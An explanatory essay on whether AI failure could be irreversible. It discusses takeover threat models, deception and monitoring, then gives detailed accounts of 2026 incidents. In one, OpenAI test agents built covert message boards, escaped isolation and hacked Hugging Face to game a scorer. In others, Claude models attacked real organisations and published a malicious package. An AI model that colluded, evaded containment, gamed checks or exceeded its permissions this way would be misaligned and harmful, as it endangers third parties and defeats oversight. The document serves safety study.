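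Some people doubt that losing control would be bad. In a comment under Kulveit's forum post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett compares it to the decline of the aristocracy after the Industrial Revolution, which most people don't regard as a misfortune. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, uses the same example as a warning. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is less comforting than Barnett suggests, because former aristocrats still lived in a society that needed human workers and taxpayers.

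Davidson goes further, arguing that well-aligned AI might govern better than people do and that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. But people could be wrong about how well aligned the AI was, and they would find out only after the handover. Their ability to reverse the handover would then matter a great deal.

### What another attempt is worth

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on being able to try again. The numbers below are an illustration, and nobody has measured them for AI. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that a failure leaves another attempt with probability *r*. Call the chance of eventual success *S*. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)*r* it fails but leaves the actor back at the start, where the chance of success is again *S*. So

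*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*rS*, which gives *S* = *p* / (1 − *r*(1 − *p*)).

| Chance of another attempt after a failure (*r*) | Eventual success if *p* = 0.3 | Eventual success if *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 75% |
| 0 | 30% | 60% |

If *p* is 0.3 and one failure in ten is final, the chance of eventual success falls from 100% to 81%, because an actor that usually fails may have to survive several failures before it succeeds. The table also shows that doubling *p* doesn't change the chance of eventual success for an actor with unlimited attempts, but raises it by 30 percentage points for an actor with only one. An intervening power can therefore recover from a bad start that could defeat a host government.

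The formula has no term for speed, so speed matters only if it changes *p* or *r*, for example because a slow failure gives people time to prepare their next attempt.

So far the actor has learned nothing from failing. Suppose instead that it gets two attempts, and that what it learns from the first raises its chance on the second from 0.3 to 0.6. Its overall chance is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Without the improvement it would be 0.51, so learning adds 21 percentage points, as much as the second attempt adds without it. If the actor has only a 50% chance of getting the second attempt, its overall chance falls back to 0.51 even with the improvement. If it has no second attempt, what it learned from the first can't help. An actor may also fail to learn from its first attempt, as the US Army did after Vietnam.

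The formula suits a series of separate attempts, such as wars. For a danger that is present all the time, the yearly risk is a better guide. A constant 1% yearly chance of decisive failure gives the 63% chance over a century mentioned in the opening section. In each year that begins without a decisive failure, the chance of avoiding one is 99%, but the chance that one has already happened passes 50% in the 69th year.

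A constant yearly risk of decisive failure can also take a long time to end in failure, but it differs from attrition. Damage builds up in attrition and in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, whereas under a constant risk humanity could be as strong in the hundredth year as in the first and still fail by chance. A long record of safe years would therefore be poor evidence that anyone had won.

The total depends heavily on what share of catastrophes are irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calculates the existential risk from catastrophes by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it proves irreversible. If the 1% is the yearly chance of any catastrophe, and one in ten is irreversible, the yearly chance of a decisive failure is 0.1%. That comes to about 10% over a century, although the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would still be roughly 63%.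 Over a thousand years, even the 0.1% adds up to about 63%. Cappelen and colleagues consider periods this long when they look for a ban on more capable AI that could protect humanity for thousands of years.

*r* alone is not enough to judge safety, because it can fall even when both recoverable and irreversible catastrophes become less likely. Suppose better precautions cut the yearly chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 0.9% to 0.1%, and of an irreversible one from 0.1% to 0.05%. The irreversible share of catastrophes would rise from a tenth to a third, so *r* would fall from 0.9 to about 0.67.

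### What the arithmetic leaves out

Nobody knows *p* for a problem that nobody has attempted, and this uncertainty lowers the chance of eventual success. If the problem is equally likely to be hard, with *p* at 0.1, or fairly easy, with *p* at 0.5, the average is still 0.3. But with *r* at 0.9, the chance of eventual success is about 72%, compared with 81% if *p* were known to be 0.3. After a first failure, the problem is probably the hard one, so the next attempt has less than a 0.3 chance of success.

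The formula also keeps *r* fixed, but several of the accounts above predict that it would fall. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, each recovery leaves society less able to recover the next time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the chance of regaining control shrinks as people become less necessary. If *p* stays at 0.3 and *r* is 0.9 after the first failure, 0.5 after the second and zero after the third, eventual success drops to about 56%. An actor that judged its prospects by its recovery from the first failure would be far too confident. *r* could also rise if an early failure led people to build better safeguards or depend less on AI.

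Finally, the formula treats every failure as either final or fully recoverable. Someone who succeeds on the fifth attempt counts the same as someone who succeeds on the first, however much damage the four failures did. The formula also leaves out relative disempowerment, in which people might permanently lose half their influence over the future. They could still try again, but with fewer resources and perhaps less to gain.

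## When an AI failure would allow no second attempt

Premise 2 implies that *r* in the retry formula might be zero for at least one kind of failure, losing control of a misaligned superintelligence. Many disputes about the premise are about how much people can learn beforehand or how likely they are to fail, neither of which the premise covers.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, described the idea of a "first critical try" in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI system at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone. A system might be dangerous if, for example, it could break into other computers and use them to build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work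 out within a century which of their ideas were any good.

Yudkowsky also describes a deadline. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. This is a separate problem from a critical try, which is one likely to prevent any further tries, as switching on a superintelligence might. A reader of one of his later essays illustrated the difference with an asteroid. If there is time to launch a rocket at the asteroid, miss and launch another, the asteroid only sets a deadline. Yudkowsky thinks AI involves both problems, and that either alone would threaten humanity.

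Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in a 2024 essay that the idea applies widely. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water could die if it were poisoned, and would then have no chance to learn from the mistake, but people don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. A small experiment near a supervolcano would also be a critical try if it could conceivably set off an eruption that killed everyone. By definition, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, so that fact is cause for alarm only if there is also a reasonable chance of failing.

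Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. They landed on the moon at the first attempt, after practising in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they needed. A critical try may also succeed through luck. Suppose developers can't tell whether a system is scheming, which means faking good behaviour so that it can gain power later. If their training method turns out never to produce schemers, they would have been safe whatever they did, but going ahead without knowing would still have been a terrible gamble.

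### Which AI systems would have to fail

Carlsmith links the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of one or more AI systems to disempower humanity. People are safe from takeover until some AI has that ability, and after that they depend on the AI choosing not to use it. They might not notice when this change happens, because each new system might have only a slightly better chance of success than the last.

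He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What disaster requires | How people might keep AI from gaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent that could take over alone tries to do so | Spread power widely and keep improving defences |
| Coordinated | A group of agents that are able to work together all join the attempt | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and limit how they can communicate |
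| Short-term correlated | Many agents seek power within a short period, perhaps without any contact | Hardest to prevent, because blocking communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlated | Many agents seek power over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

If copies of a system work towards the same goal, Carlsmith treats them as a single agent, so a unilateral takeover could involve a very large number of copies. He thinks people can and should try to ensure that no single agent is ever able to take over alone. But the most obvious protection against one powerful AI is another. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, and a country may want an AI-run army because its rival has one. If agents B, C and D restrain agent A, the four together may be stronger than everyone else. Carlsmith suggests relying more on tools that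 are not agents and on technology whose workings people can check. Even so, he expects that some group of agents will probably be able to take over by coordinating if development continues.

AI failures can be correlated without a conspiracy. A crisis might set off many of them at once, as in Christiano's story of a sudden collapse, and one visible rebellion could encourage others. The interval between failures matters a great deal. If two systems escape from their developers six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, but they may not have time if the escapes are a few days apart.

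Some groups of humans already have something like a coordinated advantage, at least within a single country. Most armies could overthrow their own government if all the soldiers agreed to. Carlsmith asks how much of people's confidence that such groups won't seize power comes from the groups' good intentions, and how much comes from other obstacles that AI might not face. Soldiers, for instance, have divided loyalties and find it hard to plot in secret, but copies of one AI system might have neither problem.

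One reader of the essay objected that people could lose meaningful control before any AI had a decisive strategic advantage, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Premise 2 could therefore be true even if nobody could identify a particular critical try.

### Yudkowsky's argument from wars and space probes

In May 2026 Yudkowsky published an essay about what he calls "oneshotness". He suggests using "irretrievability" with audiences who keep misunderstanding that word. The essay argues mainly by historical analogy.

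Yudkowsky begins with a war for national survival, which he says allows only one try. France started building the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along its borders, in 1929. Its generals had learned from the First World War, and they gave the forts underground railways to protect their supplies. Yudkowsky thinks the line would easily have held in that war. The generals left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected a German army to take at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, leaving them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly, protected by their air force, and France fell. The French could not go back to 1929 and extend the line. Their experience had also done some harm by making them confident about things that were no longer true.

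Several readers objected to the history. One cited the historian Bret Devereaux, who holds that the Maginot Line's purpose was to push any German attack north into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it. On that account the forts worked, and the mistake was in the plan for the Ardennes, which French war games had already cast doubt on. This doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's argument much, because France still had only one war in which to find out that its plan was wrong.

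Yudkowsky then responds to people who say that AI will offer many chances to correct mistakes. He imagines a French official in 1929 who says that war isn't a single try, since there will be many battles and the German battalions will cross the border one at a time. France could keep fighting after losing a battle, but not after losing the war. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. Yudkowsky calls the official's error a fallacy of composition, because the whole can fail beyond recovery even if one can recover from failures in its parts.

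The battalions also show why gradual change may not help. France had no time to build new fortifications between the arrival of the first battalion and the second. So people who are reassured by AI's gradual progress need to show that it leaves enough time to respond, not just that it has intermediate stages.

Yudkowsky then discusses testing, using the example of NASA's Mars Observer probe. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked into the feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry extremely well and had earlier probes to learn from, but they could not reproduce on the ground everything that would happen over eleven months in space.

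The safety of an AI test is a reason to doubt its result. People can only experiment freely on systems that couldn't kill them, and a capable system may work out whether it could and behave accordingly. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, though even a thief might return the ten dollars. Spacecraft tests don't have this problem, because a spacecraft can't tell that it is being tested.

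A method of repair can also fail, as the Viking 1 lander shows. Its designers had made it possible to update the software by radio in case something went wrong after launch. After six years on Mars, the lander's battery began to deteriorate, and in November 1982 engineers sent an update to improve how it discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth, so the lander could not receive a correction. Ground staff tried to regain contact but failed.

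A similar accident could happen in AI training. Developers might penalise a system for signs of deception and end up with one that deceives people without showing those signs. The update would have made it harder for them to see that another was needed. This would be worse than the Viking accident in one respect, because the Viking engineers knew at once that they had lost contact.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the proposal that several superintelligences could police each other. He argues that it doesn't provide a second try, because if people rely on it and it fails, they can't go back and choose something else. He also thinks the proposal would fail for other reasons.

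These examples show that a project may allow no second attempt despite good preparation, many recoverable parts and a plan for repairs. Yudkowsky chose most of them because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how likely such a project is to fail. Viking 1 landed safely and ran for six years before human error ended the mission. One reader pointed out that Germany's invasion of France was also a single try, and it worked. In a war for survival, each side has one try, and usually one of them wins.

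### Final, unprepared for and likely

People often combine three claims about AI failure:

- **Finality:** some failure of alignment would leave no further attempt.
- **Insufficient evidence:** what people learn before that point won't be enough to prevent the failure.
- **Likelihood:** the failure will probably happen.

Premise 2 requires only that a failure could be final. Developers without enough evidence might still succeed by luck. If they had enough evidence but ignored it, failure wouldn't be unlikely.

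Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) accepts that there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But Christiano objects that Yudkowsky conflates having to get the first critical try right with being unable to learn anything from experiments before it. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from such experiments, for example by building small models of alignment failures and by working towards standards they don't yet meet in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. He also doubts that developers will ever need to make one drastic jump from safe systems to dangerous ones, since they can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

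Christiano is less confident that people will use what they learn. He thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that the lack of a second try makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science. The US Army's neglect of counterinsurgency after Vietnam was likewise an institution's failure to use what it had learned.

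Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, wrote in a comment on Christiano's post that Yudkowsky's framing downplays trial and error on attempts that aren't critical. AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise. Marks also disagreed with Christiano about commercial pressure, arguing that nobody can sell an AI system for managing a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things, so companies may have to solve some alignment problems to make money. This seems right about faults that customers can see, but commercial pressure gives companies much less reason to check whether a system is behaving well only until it has a chance to take over.

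Deception is especially important because it could hide other problems. In the essay that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky guesses that about half of alignment problems would naturally first appear only after AI systems had begun to deceive their developers. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, they die anyway and the later problems make no difference, and if they succeed, they can go on to study the rest. His reply is persuasive as long as researchers can tell whether they have solved deception, but a deceptive system would try to make them think they had.

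Yudkowsky replies to all of these points that the question is whether people can learn enough, not whether they can learn anything. NASA learned a lot from earlier probes, and Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them, but it didn't learn enough to save the mission. One of his defenders compared the dispute to asking whether an artist will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent and being told that selling paintings brings in money.

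This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks experiments alone refute the idea of a critical try. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so Christiano's complaint doesn't fit that passage. But analogies don't help much in judging how much people can learn. A sceptical reader of the 2026 essay observed that the real disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, a quantitative question that the essay barely addresses.

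In a 2025 essay on giving AI systems safe motives, Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Such generalization is not always difficult. He is confident, for example, that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. But AI developers may be unable to judge whether a system did a complicated piece of work honestly. They can't test how it would behave in situations they can't create, and it may be working against their tests. They also understand little of what happens inside it. As systems become more capable, developers can safely test them in fewer situations.

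Researchers also have advantages that no psychologist has. They can run an AI through enormous numbers of safe situations at computer speed, isolate what triggers a bad response, change the training and run the whole set again. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems may soon be tested far more than even people in positions of great trust. Whether this is enough depends heavily on whether the system is deceptive, because one that recognises the tests could pass any number of them.

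Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods produce AI systems with strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would take over and create a world without value to humans. Carlsmith's later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), addresses how likely this is. He replies that the argument would hold if developers wanted an AI whose aims they would trust to shape the whole future, but that they can aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its motives might be strange in other ways without causing a disaster, just as a program that sorts photographs can be reliable without seeing them as people do. He adds that anyone who treats bad behaviour by today's systems as evidence of danger should also count their good behaviour as evidence.

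Carlsmith nonetheless calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to turn down chances to take control, and he thinks people who end up in that position should try to get out of it quickly. He largely agrees with Yudkowsky that such a failure would be final, but disagrees about the odds and about how much people can learn in time.

### Aligning a slightly more capable successor

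If the danger lies in a large jump from safe conditions to lethal ones, people could try to break the jump into smaller ones. Josh Clymer proposes this in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025). Developers would first build AI agents that they could trust with research tasks of about a year, then ask these agents to build others that could be trusted with two-year tasks, and so on. No generation would have to align a system vastly smarter than itself, and even a partly reliable system could help build a more reliable one. Oversight might keep up because the agents doing the checking would improve along with the agents they checked.

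The proposal responds to the claim of insufficient evidence, since each generation would face conditions close to those its makers had tested. Clymer doesn't claim it proves safety. He thinks the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%.

One critic replied in the comments that the plan assumes what it has to show, that someone can make the first trustworthy agent. Anthropic's Claude was then cheating on hour-long programming tasks. Alignment research is also harder to check than code. A person can see whether an AI altered a test to make its program pass, but may not be able to tell whether a new training method makes a system more obedient or only better at avoiding detection. Clymer answered that people need to align only the first system in the chain, which wouldn't have to be much smarter than they are or do much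 more work than they could evaluate. According to him, Yudkowsky and Soares think any AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust.

Taking small steps adds risk because there are more of them. Suppose, as an illustration, that each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its good aims. After twenty generations, the chance that the aims have survived is about 82%. If the chance for each generation is 95%, it is about 36%. These figures assume that nobody catches a mistake, which is too pessimistic for the early generations, whose failures people could probably survive and correct. Later, mistakes would have to be caught by AI systems that might have inherited them. The plan therefore depends on keeping the means of correction intact, which the Viking engineers failed to do.

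Carlsmith argues that getting through the first dangerous step doesn't end the danger, since each later step to a more powerful system must also succeed on the first try. But the first success would be some evidence that the method works, and it would provide a capable AI to help with the next step.

### France's allies and the AI's own single try

France's later recovery complicates Yudkowsky's example. The defeat of 1940 was decisive for the Third Republic, which had built the Maginot Line and which ended that July when its parliament gave full powers to Marshal Pétain. But the defeat was recoverable for France as a country, because Allied armies landed in Normandy in 1944 and drove the Germans out, with the help of French forces that had regrouped abroad.

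France recovered because it had allies whom Germany had not conquered and because most of its population had survived. Humanity's closest equivalent to an outside ally would be AI systems that remained on people's side. They might be strong enough to help, but people would then depend on them completely, as the Afghan republic depended on the Americans. Yudkowsky expects that superintelligences whose aims people had failed to set would bargain with one another and have no reason to include humans in the deal. If he is wrong, a system of rival AI powers might leave some room for recovery. The French case weakens the rule that a lost war is final, but it gives little reason to expect that humanity would be rescued.

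Another reader of the 2026 essay asked whether an AI trying to take over would also have only one try. If first attempts at hard things usually fail, the first takeover attempt should fail too, and people would survive to learn from it. This is a good objection to arguments that rely only on the difficulty of first attempts. An AI that failed might be deleted or retrained, so it would have reason to be careful. In Carlsmith's terms, a strong enough aversion to failure could outweigh its wish for power.

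Humanity would have to defeat every serious attempt, though, because a single success by an AI system would be enough. A failed attempt might eliminate one AI system but leave the others, and developers might build more. If ten systems each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. The IRA made a similar point in 1984, after its bomb in Brighton failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, when it said it needed to be lucky only once. But the British state would have carried on even if the bomb had killed her.

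People could improve these odds by learning from each failed attempt, or by refusing to build more such systems after the first. The reader who had pointed out that both sides in a war have a single try doubted that people would take lasting preventive measures after a failed takeover. An AI could also wait. MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin* describes a misaligned system that gives no sign of its aims until it is nearly certain to win. Waiting is risky for the AI because its developers may replace or retrain it in the meantime, so some systems might act too early and fail. How many do so will affect how much warning people get.

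### The aviation-safety analogy

Nicholas Decker, who blogs about economics, rejects most of this reasoning in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), a response to *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* is a set of plans for superintelligence that includes pausing development at a high level of capability to work on alignment. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue brings one down, they require inspections for it, and they also test new designs, build in backup parts and watch for anything unusual. They don't work out how to stop flying saucers from crashing, but if someone invents one, they will test it and fix its faults in the same way.

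Decker expects the same approach to work for AI because he thinks an aligned system is simply a capable one. Developers train systems to do what people want, and he sees no fundamental difference between learning to write a program and learning not to kill everyone. AI systems could also monitor each other. He takes the danger of human extinction or slavery seriously but expects it to come from people giving AI terrible orders.

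The analogy assumes that failure is recoverable. A plane crash is final for the people on board, but the aviation industry survives it, and investigators can usually examine the wreckage. Decker rightly notes that engineers also find faults before a crash, though they learned what to look for partly from earlier crashes. But his case rests on likelihood. If training normally produces aligned behaviour, it matters much less that a catastrophic failure would be final.

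Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied by asking whether Decker's method would work on Decker himself. He imagines Decker falling into Hell, where slow and fairly stupid demons put him to work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon stops doing either. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. When Decker asks whether the copies might revolt, one demon answers that beatings have fixed every problem so far and will fix any new ones as they arise. When Decker points out that slaves might obey only while they are weak, the demon beats him and considers the matter settled.

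The story is an argument against the idea that a record of good behaviour under supervision predicts good behaviour without it. An aeroplane can't learn what inspectors do about metal fatigue and then hide it, whereas a scheming AI would be an adaptive opponent. Alexander cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents cooperated to cheat on a test, as evidence that AI systems are already less like aeroplanes than Decker supposes.

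The demons also face a problem that AI developers may not. Decker wanted to be free before anyone beat him, while an AI gets its aims from training. Alexander answers that nobody knows what training instils. A child who is punished for stealing biscuits may learn that stealing is wrong, or may only learn not to get caught. He accepts that some people stay honest even when they would gain from dishonesty, and that AI systems might turn out like them. He places AI somewhere between aeroplanes and people but doesn't claim to know where.

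The main disagreement may be over whether present AI systems are aligned, as a reader of Decker's post pointed out. Both sides expect future AI to resemble present AI in the respects that matter. Decker thinks present systems are aligned and concludes that later ones will be too. His critics think present systems follow the letter of an instruction while doing things they know people wouldn't want, and they expect later ones to do the same with far more power.

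## What survivable AI failures can teach

If one kind of AI failure would be final, people have to learn what they can from earlier failures. AI developers could learn from a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI incident that people survive, as an army can learn from a lost campaign.

People can learn from a survivable AI failure only if somebody notices it and works out what caused it. The lesson also has to hold for later, more capable systems, because their failures might allow no second attempt. An AI failure can go unnoticed for months, whereas an army knows when it has been defeated. Nobody in Washington could overlook the fall of Saigon, though people still argue about why it fell.

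A weakness in any one of the three conditions limits the benefit of the others. In the earlier arithmetic, learning from a failed first attempt raised the chance of success on the second from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that people notice 80% of failures, correctly explain 60% of those they notice, and find that the lesson carries over in half of those they explain. They would then learn from 24% of failures, and the average chance of success on the second attempt would be about 0.37.

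### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act over many steps without a person directing each one. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

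*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

They trace the trouble to impossible tasks. In an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks, the specified flaw doesn't give access to the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave notes for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software. On the evening of 8 July one agent posted a request for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. By the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack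 on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the research paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that the automated scorer would check their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They therefore set up large joint projects to find out how the scorer worked and how to satisfy it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer rather than to steal answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have got full marks by simply submitting the flags.

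The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time took part. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the runs stopped abruptly, including those of the main coordinators, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

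Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. The joint projects needed experiments that would probably ruin the task of any agent that tried them, so coordinators recruited agents that had little of their working budget left. One recruit agreed and then tried to delay for two hours. It went ahead after another agent told it that its task was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, which may explain part of this behaviour.

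In another case, an agent announced a risky test and never reported back, and others posted warnings not to repeat it. The failure was decisive for that agent but recoverable for the group, which learned from it much as an army can learn from a patrol that doesn't return.

### What OpenAI noticed beforehand

The attack followed two months of smaller incidents, described in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the internet access.

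On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and they kept using it until it failed under the load on 4 July.

Responders then found evidence of the takeover. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and informed the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different route and started a new message board.

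People at OpenAI noticed the failure in June but did not understand it. They seem to have treated it mainly as a fault in one piece of software, which they repaired quickly. The repair did not address the larger problem, which was that many agents were trying to get around their limits and helping each other do it. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response.

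A survivable failure can teach an AI system as well as its developers. The early failures had also changed the AI system, which appears to have learned more between May and July than its developers did. The research model behind most of the attack was partly trained while the first message board was active. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as the run went on. It also found that training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. One task required an agent to give a post on a mock social media site a particular time, although the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward.

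OpenAI took a while to recognise even the break-in as its own. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while following up an alert about agents in its own systems, and told the public a day later.

### How well the investigators understood it

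Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. Each return visit changed their account considerably. At first, for example, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had directed much of the work.

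The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught some errors in the analysis and expect they missed others. They saw no sign that the model was lying to them but are not confident they would have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small false entries, which agents had made while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer.

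The agreed scope left out some of the most useful questions for preventing a repeat: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by the report's conclusions.

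OpenAI's explanation combines three causes: impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. Its figures support the first well. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and 198 of them (22%) have never been solved by any model. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group.

OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. Its scale may have been rare, but impossible tasks and persistent models were not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test that it had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

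### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July and turned up three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. In each, Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it with access. Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic could at first reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

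Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. It dated from January, and the first search had missed the transcripts that contained it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In July Anthropic judged that the first three incidents had more to do with how people set up and ran the tests than with misalignment in the models. It argued that Claude had believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything it found was part of the exercise.

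Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now blames two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

Researchers reached this view partly by rerunning the incidents from chosen points in the transcripts, after changing the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

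Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed it had permission. In reruns from the original transcript, it engaged with the company's systems about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when researchers added a banner saying access was not permitted, and to zero when they added an explicit instruction. Although both models had attacked real organisations, a clear statement of what was off limits would probably have stopped Claude Opus 4.7 but not the other model.

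The reruns also undercut Anthropic's tentative suggestion in July that more advanced models behave better. The suggestion came from the third incident, in which a newer research model realised that its target was real and stopped by itself. When researchers restarted the model from that point, it backed off only about 5% of the time.

Researchers can rerun an AI incident with one fact changed, but historians can't do that with a military campaign such as the Tet Offensive. This is partly why Nagl and Gentile could go on disagreeing about what better methods would have achieved. Rerunning an incident shows what a model responds to, but not how it came to respond that way. Anthropic looked for the source of the selective reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause.

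### Near misses and rehearsals

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations learn from very few past cases. One strategy they describe is to examine each event in more detail and interpret it in more than one way. Another is to add events that did not quite happen, such as near misses and simulations. Anthropic's reruns use both strategies to some extent.

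Near misses are useful because they do less harm than disasters and are usually more common. The AISI case had an impossible task and a persistent model, two of OpenAI's three causes, and it harmed nobody. But March and colleagues point out that people can take a near miss as a warning, because a disaster could have happened, or as proof that their defences work, because it didn't. On 6 July, OpenAI's staff could have concluded that their defences worked, since an alert had sounded and responders had found an intrusion and dealt with it within about a day.

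March and colleagues also describe a tension between agreeing on what an event means and interpreting it correctly. An organisation has to settle on an interpretation before it can act, and the one that everybody accepts may be wrong. OpenAI describes the July incident as a rare combination of events, while Cotra thinks it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. With only one such incident, nobody can settle which view is closer to the truth. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* cautions in its abstract that these ways of learning guarantee neither valid knowledge nor an organisation's survival.

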